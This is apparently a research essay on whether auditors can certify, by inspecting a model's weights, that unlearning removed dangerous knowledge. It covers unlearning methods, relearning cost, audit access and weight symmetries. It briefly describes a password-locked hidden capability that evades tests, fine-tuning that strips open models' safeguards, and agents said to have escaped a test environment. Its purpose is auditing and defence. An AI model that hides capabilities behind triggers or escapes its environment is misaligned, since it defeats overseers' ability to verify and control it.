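# Can inspecting a model's weights certify that a dangerous capability is gone?

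## Weights, unlearning and what an auditor is given

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. It began as a response to privacy laws, which in some places give people the right to have their data deleted. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) extended it to dangerous knowledge. Large language models learn from text from across the internet, some of which would help a person make a pathogen or break into a power grid. A developer may try to remove that knowledge before releasing a model, and a regulator or hired auditor may then have to confirm that it is gone.

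Questioning a model can miss a capability, because a model that fails to produce an answer under one set of prompts can still produce it under another. A weight-level audit is appealing because it draws evidence from the model's weights as well as its replies.

### What weights are and how training sets them

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Engineers fix the architecture, which is the sequence of calculations, before training starts. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers used in those calculations. A large model has billions of them. Together with the architecture, they determine everything the model computes, so anyone with a copy of both has the complete model.

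Training sets a model's weights, starting from random values. The model predicts each next token in a batch of text, and a quantity called the loss measures how bad those predictions were. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is zero for a certain and correct prediction and grows without limit as that probability shrinks. The training program then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this with new batches of text, for trillions of tokens in a large model. No step assigns a fact to a particular place in the weights. Because the starting values and the order of the text are usually random, two runs on the same data end in different weights.

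Nearly all large language models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that researchers still use. Each token first becomes a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the start of the residual stream, which passes through every layer. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, does a calculation, multiplies the result by another matrix, and writes to the stream by adding the product back in. At any depth, the stream is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into scores for the next token.

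Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, using several attention heads that work in parallel. In "The capital of France is", a head can copy information about "France" to the position of "is", where the model has to predict the next word. MLP layers work on one position at a time. Each neuron in them takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result.

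An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. If the stream has 4,096 numbers, each such layer has 16,384 neurons and two matrices of about 67 million weights each. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the number of neurons that have written to the stream is a hundred times its number of dimensions. The neurons' outputs have to overlap, so an auditor cannot expect to find one number that stands for one piece of knowledge. They worked with toy models that had at most two layers and no MLPs, and reported much less success with MLP layers. This is a problem for an audit of knowledge, because most of the evidence suggests that facts are stored in the MLP layers.

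### Small changes: fine-tuning, adapters and edits

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of text, and it can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a variant that takes less computation, freezes an original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. If the thin side is 8 numbers wide, the 67-million-weight matrix above needs only 163,840 trained numbers. Developers can keep B and A, together called the adapter, in a separate file or add their product to W permanently. If the adapter is separate, an auditor who receives only the base weights has not examined the model that actually runs.

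Model editing has a narrower target, a single fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found that the activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes as it runs) that decide a factual prediction are in the middle MLP layers, at the tokens that name the subject. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the output matrix W of one such layer as a lookup table that maps a vector k, which stands for the subject, to a vector v, which carries the fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) gives the example of replacing the correct answer "France" with "England". ROME searches for a vector v* that makes the model output "England", then adds a matrix Δ to W such that (W + Δ)k* ≈ v*, where k* is the vector for the subject being edited.

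The added matrix has rank one, which means that it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. The simplest one that works is

Δ = (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*),

and multiplying it by k* gives exactly the missing difference, v* − Wk*. (ROME's own formula adds a correction to protect the other facts that pass through the same matrix.) In the running example 20,480 numbers specify the whole edit, although it may alter all 67 million entries of the matrix. "Small" here describes the pattern of the change and says little about how many weights moved.

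### How unlearning methods work

Unlearning has a wider target than one fact, and developers define it with two bodies of text. The forget set holds what the model should lose, such as papers on enhancing viruses, and the retain set holds a sample of what it should keep. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the general recipe as further training that minimises

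(forget loss) + λ × (retain loss),

where λ sets how heavily the method weighs the preservation of everything else. The twelve methods they compare differ mainly in the forget loss.

The oldest approach is gradient ascent, which tries to reverse training by raising the model's prediction loss on the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Negative Preference Optimization* why this tends to wreck the model. The updates do not shrink once the model has stopped predicting that text, so the weights keep changing and the output turns to gibberish.

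Their alternative, NPO, borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but uses only the worse ones. In effect, it is gradient ascent that weakens as the model becomes less likely to give the answer it is meant to forget. Let r be the probability that the current model gives a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent update for that answer by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where β is a constant the developer picks. Both r and the multiplier start at 1. With β at 1, an answer that has become a hundred times less likely gets about 2% of the full update. On TOFU, a test built from the biographies of 200 invented authors, earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth of the material, while Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results with half.

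RMU, which Li and colleagues developed for unlearning hazardous knowledge, trains on the model's activations rather than its output. On forget-set text, it moves the residual stream at a chosen layer toward a fixed random vector, so later layers receive noise as input. On retain-set text, it keeps the activations close to their original values. Another group of methods trains the model to answer "I don't know".

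These losses reward a change in the model's outputs or internal computations on text like the forget set. They don't measure whether the knowledge is still in the model, and knowledge that seemed to be gone has often come back after a little retraining.

Unlearning methods all aim for the same ideal, which Zhang and colleagues define as the model that the same training would have produced from the retain set alone. Retraining from scratch would always produce this never-taught model, but for a large model it is usually too expensive.

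### WMDP, the usual yardstick

Most claims that a model has lost dangerous knowledge rest on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test that Li and colleagues published with RMU. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which specialists wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. Publishing dangerous questions would itself be a hazard, so the test covers knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or forms part of the dangerous kind. As a check, the team withheld 122 biology questions it judged too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

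Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25% on average. Over the full set, a guessing model would score between roughly 23.6% and 26.4% about 95% of the time. An early version of RMU, then named CUT, lowered the biosecurity score of Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, from 65.5% to 29.3%. The model's average on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its scores on that test's ordinary virology and computer security questions dropped sharply.

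A score near 25% is ambiguous, though. Fan and colleagues applied both NPO and RMU to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and got WMDP accuracies of 28% with NPO and 27% with RMU. On MMLU, the NPO model scored 46% and the RMU model 60%. When the researchers dropped the options and asked for free answers, the original model's reply contained the correct fact 70% of the time, the RMU model's 16% and the NPO model's 2%. But the NPO model had lost much of its ability to write answers at all. In the example they print, it repeats a meaningless fragment over and over. An auditor cannot distinguish that kind of damage from the selective loss of some biology using a multiple-choice score alone.

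### Why open weights raise the stakes

A company that keeps its weights private and sells access through an API, which takes in text and returns answers, has other defences if unlearning fails. It can filter requests, screen replies, close accounts and withdraw the model. Li and colleagues had this setting in mind. They left fine-tuning after unlearning out of their threat model because a closed provider can always apply unlearning last, just before serving the model, and they stated that their work does not deal with relearning in open models.

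An open-weight developer publishes the model's weights without the filters that surround them. The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse, which users can train away. In August 2026, researchers at Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit, reported defeating the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested (University of Waterloo, *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale for harm’*, 2026). Removing safeguards also takes less skill than it used to. The radio station WYSU, in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), reported that the process once took deep expertise but had become far more accessible within months. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted some 7,000 models on Hugging Face, a public repository, that people had fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards.

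These findings concern refusals, which were never meant to remove knowledge, but they show that an open model's last safeguard is what its weights contain. That safeguard is weak so far. According to Casper, current techniques withstand a couple of hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning at best. A developer also cannot recall a bad release, because open weights and modified versions of them are easy to distribute, as noted in NTIA's *Public Safety*, a US government analysis. A certificate for an open model therefore has to cover what others may do to the weights after release. OpenAI addressed this problem in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, by fine-tuning its own open model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The result still fell short of o3, a closed model the company already sold. The paper estimates what one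 well-equipped attacker could achieve, without claiming that the knowledge is absent.

### What an auditor may hold

Audits are usually classified by the auditor's access. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, where the auditor can only send queries and read outputs, from white-box access, which adds weights and activations, and outside-the-box access, which covers code, documentation, data and the developer's internal test results. But Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, count training data and saved checkpoints as part of white-box access, and they warn that in practice investigators often have only some of this material, such as the weights without the data. Because the labels vary, it is safer to list each item the auditor was given when the question is whether knowledge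 has been removed.

| What the auditor holds | A question it could answer |
|---|---|
| Query access only | Does the model reveal the knowledge under the prompts the auditor tried? |
| The final weights | Do the activations carry traces of the knowledge, and how much further training brings it back? |
| The weights before and after removal | Which weights did the developer change, by how much, and in what pattern? |
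| A never-taught model | How does a model that really lacks the knowledge score, and how fast does it learn? |
| The training data and logs | Did the model ever see the material, and did the developer carry out the steps it reports? |

Several of the things an auditor may be given are useful only if something else can be trusted. Subtracting the old weights from the new gives the weight diff, which is of little use unless the "before" file is the true starting point. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend that investigators hash and sign weights and datasets. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so it can be used to check that the model examined is the model released.

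*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines exact unlearning as producing a model that is statistically indistinguishable from the models that retraining without the forget set would produce. Because training is random, retraining could produce many models with different weights, and an auditor who has trained one never-taught model has only one sample from that distribution.

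According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators rarely if ever receive training data or model internals, and developers decide what they do receive. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe the only external investigation conducted after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers worked for six days in OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. Companies resist wider access because it may expose trade secrets and personal data.

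There is some evidence that greater access helps auditors. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with the weights and the training data uncovered a model's hidden objective and a team limited to an API did not. Because the successful team had both, the result does not show how much the weights alone contributed. In their own experiments on detecting lies by four large language models, some access to the hidden layers helped a good deal and deeper access added little. On kinds of lie that were absent from the detector's training data, more access was sometimes no better. Those detectors also learned from examples already labelled as lies or honest replies. An auditor looking for removed knowledge would need the equivalent, models known to have the knowledge and models known to lack it, but developers almost never build models of the second kind.

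## What it means for a capability to be gone, and to certify it

A developer who reports that a capability is gone may mean only that the model didn't show it in the tests someone ran. They may also mean that no input brings the capability out, that no easy change to the weights restores it, or that the weights are what training without the forbidden data would have produced. Some of these claims can be true of a model while others are false, so an auditor has to know which one a certificate is supposed to cover.

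### Four claims

| Claim | Exact form | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Test failure | On a stated, finite set of prompts, the model scores no higher than a stated threshold, such as chance | A rerun of the same tests with a higher score |
| Silence | No permitted input makes the model show the capability | One input that works |
| Resistance | No change of weights within a stated budget makes the model pass the tests | One change within the budget that works |
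| Clean history | The removal procedure yields weights with the same probability distribution as training without the forbidden data | A statistical difference between models made in the two ways |

Clean history is another name for exact unlearning, which *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) writes as an equation. Let A(D) be the model trained on data D, F the forbidden part of D, and U the removal procedure. A clean history means that U(D, F, A(D)) has the same distribution as A(D \ F), where D \ F is the data without the forbidden part. (Certified unlearning usually means a looser version, in which two small numbers, ε and δ, limit how far the distributions may differ.) Exact unlearning is a property of the procedure, so a single file of weights can't have it by itself.

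Silence implies test failure if the test prompts are among the permitted inputs and we ignore lucky guesses. Resistance also implies test failure, because leaving the weights unchanged is within any budget. No other claim in the table implies another.

Suppose a developer trains a model to discuss pathogens only when the prompt contains a random ten-token password. An auditor who doesn't know the password will find no sign of the capability in tests, but the model isn't silent, because a prompt with the password still elicits the capability. If the developer also found a way to keep fine-tuning from making the model discuss pathogens without the password, the model would have resistance without silence.

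It is easy to stop a model from showing a capability without making that capability hard to restore. A bias is a weight that a network adds to a score whatever the input, and a large enough negative bias on a word stops a model from ever producing it. Anyone with the weights can change that number back. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows something similar in small networks that compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. The researchers trained only the output stage to stop reconstructing one feature, so the compressed numbers still contained it. In networks that stored two features as opposite directions on one line, restoring the original bias made the feature detectable in the output again.

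A model that was never trained on dangerous material may still have little resistance to learning it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to about a billion weights from scratch, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For one set of models, they first removed the fifth of the training text that was most related to medicine. They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until it predicted such text as well as a model trained on everything. Although the largest filtered model had been trained on little medical text, it needed only 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, about 0.0005% of what it had originally trained on.

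In their other models, Glarou and Jaggi added a step of gradient ascent on the most strongly medical documents at every fiftieth training step. The forbidden text therefore shaped these weights, so their history is not clean. But the largest of these models needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up. With a budget of one million tokens, it would pass a test of resistance, while the filtered model would fail despite its clean history.

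A never-taught model can also fail to be silent, because the user can supply the missing knowledge. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that has lost every trace of the word "bomb" but still knows chemistry. A user describes a substance with the right properties under another name, and the model works out a recipe. No unlearning method can improve on a never-taught model here, so they conclude that developers still have to filter inputs and outputs, which they can't do once the weights are public. The example also shows why the definition of silence has to specify which inputs are permitted, since any model that can copy text will fail if the prompt may contain the full recipe.

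Even a model that was never trained on the forbidden data may show the capability in tests, since that data may not be its only source. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, a few of which quoted a little French. Users could still get basic French out of it. Shumailov and colleagues trace the mismatch between removing data and removing a capability to unlearning's origins in privacy, where the concern is particular records, while a safety regulator cares about what the model can do.

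### Relearning cost

Since a model that never had some knowledge may pick it up quickly, a fixed budget can't show whether unlearning removed anything. The cost has to be compared with the cost for a never-taught model. Let C(M) be the least further training, in tokens or computation, that brings a model M up to a chosen target score. The relative relearning cost is

R = C(audited model) / C(never-taught model),

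where the two models have the same architecture and size. If R is far below 1, the knowledge was suppressed. If it is near 1, restoring the knowledge takes about as much work as teaching it for the first time, which is what removal means. Above 1, the audited model is harder to teach than one that never had the knowledge.

In an example with invented numbers, a model scores 70% on a four-option test before unlearning and 25% afterwards, and a never-taught model also scores 25%. The auditor sets a target of 65% and fine-tunes both models on the same textbooks. The never-taught model reaches the target after 50 million tokens and the unlearned model after 1 million, so R is 0.02. If the unlearned model had needed 45 million tokens, R would have been 0.9, but its test score before fine-tuning would still have been 25%.

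R depends on the target score. An unlearned model may regain most of its original score immediately and then stall, so a target equal to the original score can make shallow suppression look like removal. Setting a somewhat lower target, or reporting R at several targets, avoids this.

The measured R also depends on how good the attack is. C is a minimum over all ways of training, but an auditor knows only the best one tried so far. Finding a better recipe for the audited model would lower R, while finding a better one for the never-taught model would raise it. Glarou and Jaggi dealt with this by using, for each model, the learning rate and schedule that reached the target with the fewest tokens. The choice of training data also matters. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found that image classifiers could regain nearly all of their accuracy on forgotten examples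 after fine-tuning on retained examples alone. An auditor who fine-tunes only on forbidden material could therefore miss the attack that needs the least training.

R can exceed 1. In *UNO* (2025), unlearned image generators were harder to reteach than a never-taught one was to teach on handwritten digits, but easier on celebrity faces. A large R can still mean that little retraining is needed. For Glarou and Jaggi's largest suppressed model, R is about 20, but the divisor is only 100,000 tokens. Relearning therefore takes 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the model's original training. A certificate should report the absolute amount of retraining alongside R.

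Neither figure measures how much capability is missing. Rathi and Radford hid individual medical tokens from a model with 1.8 billion weights, which then predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. That is a very large loss of capability, but it is weak evidence of how long the loss would last. A one-billion-weight model that Glarou and Jaggi trained with the same kind of filtering caught up on PubMed after 230,000 tokens. Some of that gain may have come from learning the style of PubMed papers, which is easier than learning medicine.

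### The three-level scheme

In a July 2026 survey of unlearning, Shankar and colleagues sort results into three levels. In behavioural suppression, the model stops producing the forbidden material under ordinary prompts. In representation-level attenuation, traces of the material in the model's internal activations are weaker, though partial recovery may still be possible. In true forgetting, the model behaves like one trained without the forget set (the data to be unlearned), and its activations carry no information from that data.

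Behavioural suppression is close to test failure. It falls short of silence because, as Shankar and colleagues note, adversarial prompts may still recover the knowledge. None of their levels corresponds to silence itself. True forgetting applies the idea of a clean history to a single model. Attenuation is harder to place, because its definition sets no threshold for how weak the traces must be or how hard the knowledge must be to recover. A model whose activations carry half as much information about a subject might need a little retraining to recover it, or a lot.

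*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) describes the gap between behaviour and representation more exactly. It treats the sensitive content of an answer as a random variable and bounds how much information the outputs and hidden activations carry about it. Making the model's final stage insensitive to that content can bring the information in the outputs close to zero, but it doesn't change the lower bound for the activations, which depends only on the earlier layers.

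The survey also ranks its levels by the security they provide. Behavioural suppression is enough to stop a model from reciting copyrighted text, but hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting. Shankar and colleagues consider this the only level that protects against an attacker who has the weights. No method they reviewed reached it, and they conclude that current tests can't certify that a model has reached it.

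The ladder works for an attacker who looks for leftover knowledge but fails for one who teaches the model that knowledge again, as Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models show. By the survey's definition, those models are much closer to true forgetting than the suppressed ones, yet at the largest size they took about one-twentieth of the effort to teach. An auditor of an open-weight model would want to know both whether the knowledge is there and how much effort it takes to add it.

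### Facts, skills and what a model can work out

A fact is a single piece of information, such as a person's year of birth. A skill is a procedure that works on cases the model has not met before, such as finding the shortest route through a network. The difference matters because a model may be able to rebuild a lost skill by reasoning, if the skill follows from basic principles. It can't deduce a stranger's exact birthday from general knowledge, so if the birthday is gone from the weights, reasoning won't bring it back.

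A model can also rebuild many deleted facts from what it still knows. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish axioms, the basic pieces of knowledge, from theorems, which a model can derive from them. For example, if a developer deletes "tiger" but leaves "big", "striped" and "cat", the model can still put together the idea of a big, striped cat. Deleting those three concepts as well would damage what the model knows about zebras.

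Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) define this formally in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Let K be the set of facts a model holds, U the facts that unlearning removed, and ℛ a set of logical rules. The model has deeply unlearned a fact k if k does not follow from the remaining facts, K \ U, under the rules in ℛ. In their example, the fact to forget is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. Deleting that fact isn't enough if the model still holds that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. They tested four unlearning methods on four models, using 100 invented people and 48 rules about family relationships. When used to deeply unlearn a single fact, the methods either removed too little or lost more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

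Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, repeated the exercise with much larger models and relationships from the Harry Potter books. They scored how thoroughly unlearning broke the chains of facts that lead to each target, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the NPO method on Gemma4-31B-Base, an open Google model, forgetting the targets alone scored 0.57. Forgetting every supporting fact they found scored 1.00, but the model changed its answers about all the neighbouring facts they checked and scored zero on a reasoning benchmark. Removing a small set of facts, chosen so that every chain they found lost at least one link, scored 0.70 and did far less damage. On a second model, Qwen3.5-27B, even the full removal left most abilities intact.

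Skills don't come with a list of 48 rules, so it takes an experiment to find out whether a model can derive a skill. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (April 2026), Zhao, Luo and colleagues tried this with 20 classic computer science algorithms. They took three open models with 4 to 12 billion weights and made a separate unlearned copy for each algorithm. They first fine-tuned the model to decline questions about the algorithm, then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a second model to reward only readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. The forget-set questions were all conceptual, with no programming tasks. Afterwards, the three models revealed nothing about the algorithm in 96%, 94% and 90% of their answers to probing questions.

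The researchers then gave each model programming problems that called for the lost algorithm. The model could run code, and when a solution failed, a copy of the model criticised it and the model tried again. A solution counted only if it passed all the tests within a time limit set to match the algorithm's speed. Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm in each of three conditions: no hint, a high-level hint about the approach, and a step-by-step explanation in words.

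| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | After, no hint | After, high-level hint | After, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0% | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Between them, the models recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms without hints. Difficulty explains much of which ones they recovered. They recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms rated 2 or 3 on a Chinese programming site's difficulty scale, and none of the six rated 4 or higher. Kadane's algorithm, which finds the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum, is among the simplest. No probe found any trace of it in the unlearned Qwen3-4B-Thinking, so an auditor who relied on the probes would have cleared the model, but it then solved 96.1% of the problems.

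The same model's success rate on Moore's voting algorithm, which finds a majority item in a list with a single counter, fell from 96.1% to zero. The high-level hint left it at zero, but the step-by-step explanation raised it to 100%. The model could still write the program once the steps were explained, but it did not work out the algorithm itself.

Some of the 11 successes may be leftover memory rather than reinvention, because the models had learned the algorithms before unlearning them. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on the ability to invent. A model can also fail while the knowledge is still in its weights. In another experiment, the researchers left the weights unchanged but blocked the tokens that begin algorithm names while the model was writing. The recovery rate fell by an average of 23 percentage points across four models. For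 Qwen3-4B-Thinking, success with the Stoer–Wagner algorithm, which finds the links with the smallest total weight whose removal splits a network in two, fell from 69.5% to zero.

The study does show that failing to describe a method and failing to carry it out are separate results, and a certificate for a skill has to cover the second. Finding out whether a model derived the method or remembered it would require comparing it with a model that was never taught the method. A model that reasons better could also derive more from the same remaining knowledge. So a certificate that a skill is gone needs to state how many attempts, which tools and how much help it allows. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved the Floyd–Warshall problem, another shortest-path task, once in 128 attempts without a hint. At that rate, an auditor who stopped after ten attempts would have had a 92% chance of seeing only failures.

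### Proof, evidence and error

A certificate is a claim that a capability is absent, with a defined scope and either a proof or a known error rate. The scope specifies the capability, what is being claimed about it, and the limits of that claim. For example, the claim might be that the model never shows the capability on a permitted set of inputs, or that retraining within a given budget doesn't restore it. A proof covers every case within the scope if its assumptions hold. Without a proof, we have evidence only from the cases someone examined, and it supports a certificate only if we know how often the same examination gives a wrong answer.

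An inspection can err by certifying a model that still has the capability (a false clearance) or by rejecting one that lacks it (a false alarm). A stricter threshold makes false clearances rarer and false alarms more common. When a model's weights are about to become public, a false clearance is usually the worse mistake, because nobody can recall the release.

One example is enough to show that a capability is present, if luck can't explain it and the prompt didn't supply the answer. A single correct answer on a four-option test isn't enough, because it could be a guess. Showing that a capability is absent requires a claim about every case. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, and a claim of silence must hold for all of them and for longer prompts. For resistance, the cases are all the feasible ways to change billions of weights, and a failed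 attack rules out only one of them.

Testing a model on random prompts can show that a capability rarely appears, but not that it is gone. If a fraction p of a population of prompts brings the capability out, then n prompts drawn at random from that population all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After 3,000 misses in a row, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.1%. That is useful if users choose their prompts in roughly the way the auditor did, but an attacker doesn't choose at random. If a password of ten random tokens unlocks the capability, p is 10⁻⁵⁰ among ten-token prompts, but anyone who knows the password can unlock it on the first try.

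Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an auditor tests a method on 100 models that secretly keep a capability and 100 that never had it. The method wrongly clears 10 of the first group and wrongly rejects 5 of the second. How far to trust a clearance depends on these error rates and on how often unlearning works. If developers submit 1,000 models and 900 of them still have the capability, the method would clear 90 of those and 95 of the 100 clean ones, so nearly half of the 185 certified models would still be dangerous.

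Those rates also apply only to models like the ones in the trial. If all 100 models with a hidden capability had been through RMU, the 10% figure would not apply to a model locked with a password.

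## When different weights compute the same function

A model's weights determine its outputs, but two sets of weights can differ in almost every number and still give the same output for every input.

### Identifiability

Statisticians met this problem long before neural networks became practical. In 1950, Koopmans and Reiersøl studied when economic data can reveal the mechanism that produced them, and in 1971 Rothenberg gave definitions for any model with numerical parameters. Each setting of the parameters implies a probability distribution for the data. Two settings are observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution, so no amount of data can distinguish them. A setting is identifiable if no other setting is equivalent to it.

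Suppose that y = a × b × x, plus random noise. We can learn the product ab from data on x and y, but not a and b separately, so a = 2, b = 3 is equivalent to a = 1, b = 6, and to every other point on the curve ab = 6. In the model y = a²x, only a = 3 and a = −3 give y = 9x. Rothenberg called such values locally identifiable, because neither has an equivalent nearby. Under mild conditions, a parameter setting is locally identifiable exactly when small changes to it in any direction have a first-order effect on the predictions.

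For a neural network, the function from inputs to outputs takes the place of the distribution. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, call the rule that turns weights into functions the realization map. Many weight settings θ can lead to one function f, and together they form its fibre:

fibre of f = {θ : f_θ = f}.

Two weight settings in the same fibre are functionally equivalent, meaning they compute the same function. Observational equivalence is a weaker relation in an audit. Statisticians define it assuming unlimited data, but an auditor sees answers to only a limited list of prompts, so two models can match on every prompt tested and still compute different functions.

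A parameter symmetry is a rule for changing a model's weights that leaves the function they compute unchanged, whatever the starting weights. Ordinary architectures all have some symmetries, so the useful question is whether weights that compute the same function always differ only by a known list of them.

### Reordering, rescaling and flipping neurons

Take a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

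f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x + 1) + 4·ReLU(x − 1).

ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. At x = 2 the neurons contribute 15 and 4, so the output is 19. Listing the second neuron first changes the incoming weights from (2, 1) to (1, 2), the biases from (1, −1) to (−1, 1) and the outgoing weights from (3, 4) to (4, 3). The output is still 19, because addition doesn't depend on order.

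ReLU also allows a neuron's weights to be rescaled without changing the function. Multiplying a number by 10 before or after applying ReLU gives the same result, so 0.3·ReLU(20x + 10) equals 3·ReLU(2x + 1) for every x. Any positive factor works, and each neuron can have its own. A negative factor fails because ReLU keeps positive numbers but replaces negative ones with zero.

Older networks often use tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. It doesn't allow rescaling, since tanh(20) is nowhere near ten times tanh(2). But tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so 3·tanh(2x + 1) equals −3·tanh(−2x − 1), and flipping the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (Shen, 2023) lists which changes each common activation function permits, and all of them permit reordering.

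A layer of n neurons can be ordered in n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 ways, which is 6 for three neurons. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) gives the figure for 128 neurons as about 3.86 × 10²¹⁵. Each MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons and so about 10^53,000 orders. The model has 32 of these layers, and each can be reordered independently, so reordering alone gives about 10^1,700,000 functionally equivalent copies of the model.

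Llama's neurons don't use plain ReLU. Each computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one (the gate) through a smooth curve, and multiplies the result by the other. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives the rescaling that still leaves the function unchanged, which multiplies the weights of the ungated sum by c, divides the neuron's output weights by c, and leaves the gate's weights alone.

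### Queries, keys and position

An attention head scores how relevant one position in the text is to another. It multiplies the residual stream at one position by a matrix W_Q to get a query vector, and at the other by a matrix W_K to get a key vector, then takes their dot product. With query (3, 4) and key (2, 1), the score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. Doubling the first number of the query and halving the first number of the key leaves the score at 10. Adding the query's second number to its first and subtracting the key's first number from its second also leaves it unchanged, since the vectors become (7, 4) and (2, −1) and the score is 7 × 2 + 4 × (−1) = 10.

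In general, any invertible matrix S can multiply the queries if its inverse transpose multiplies the keys:

(S⁻ᵀk)ᵀ(Sq) = kᵀS⁻¹Sq = kᵀq.

Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, counts the resulting redundancy. If each query has D numbers, S has D² entries, so there are D² independent ways to change a head's query and key weights without changing what the head computes. These account for half of those weights' degrees of freedom when a single head is as wide as the residual stream, and one sixteenth when there are eight heads, each an eighth as wide. The value and output matrices, which determine what a head copies and where it writes the result, have the same kind of redundancy.

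The way a model encodes position can limit this freedom. The original transformer adds a fixed vector for each position to the input before the attention layers. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that this leaves every symmetry of attention intact. Llama and most other recent models instead use rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position m and a key at position n, the score becomes qᵀRk, where the rotation R depends on m − n. S and its inverse are now on opposite sides of R, so they cancel only if applying S before the rotation gives the same result as applying it after. Tran and colleagues prove that the only changes that meet this condition rotate and scale each pair separately. That takes two numbers per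 pair, or D in all, so a head with D = 128 has 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. RoPE doesn't affect the value and output matrices, which keep their full freedom.

In many models, several query heads also share one key matrix and one value matrix. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) shows that every head in such a group must use the same S. Llama-3.1-8B has eight groups of four query heads, with each head 128 numbers wide, which gives the following totals.

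| Change within one layer of Llama-3.1-8B | Freedom |
|---|---|
| Reorder MLP neurons | about 10^53,000 orders |
| Reorder attention heads, keeping the groups together | about 4 × 10¹⁵ orders |
| Rescale MLP neurons | 14,336 free numbers |
| Change queries and keys together | 1,024 free numbers |
| Change values and outputs together | 131,072 free numbers |

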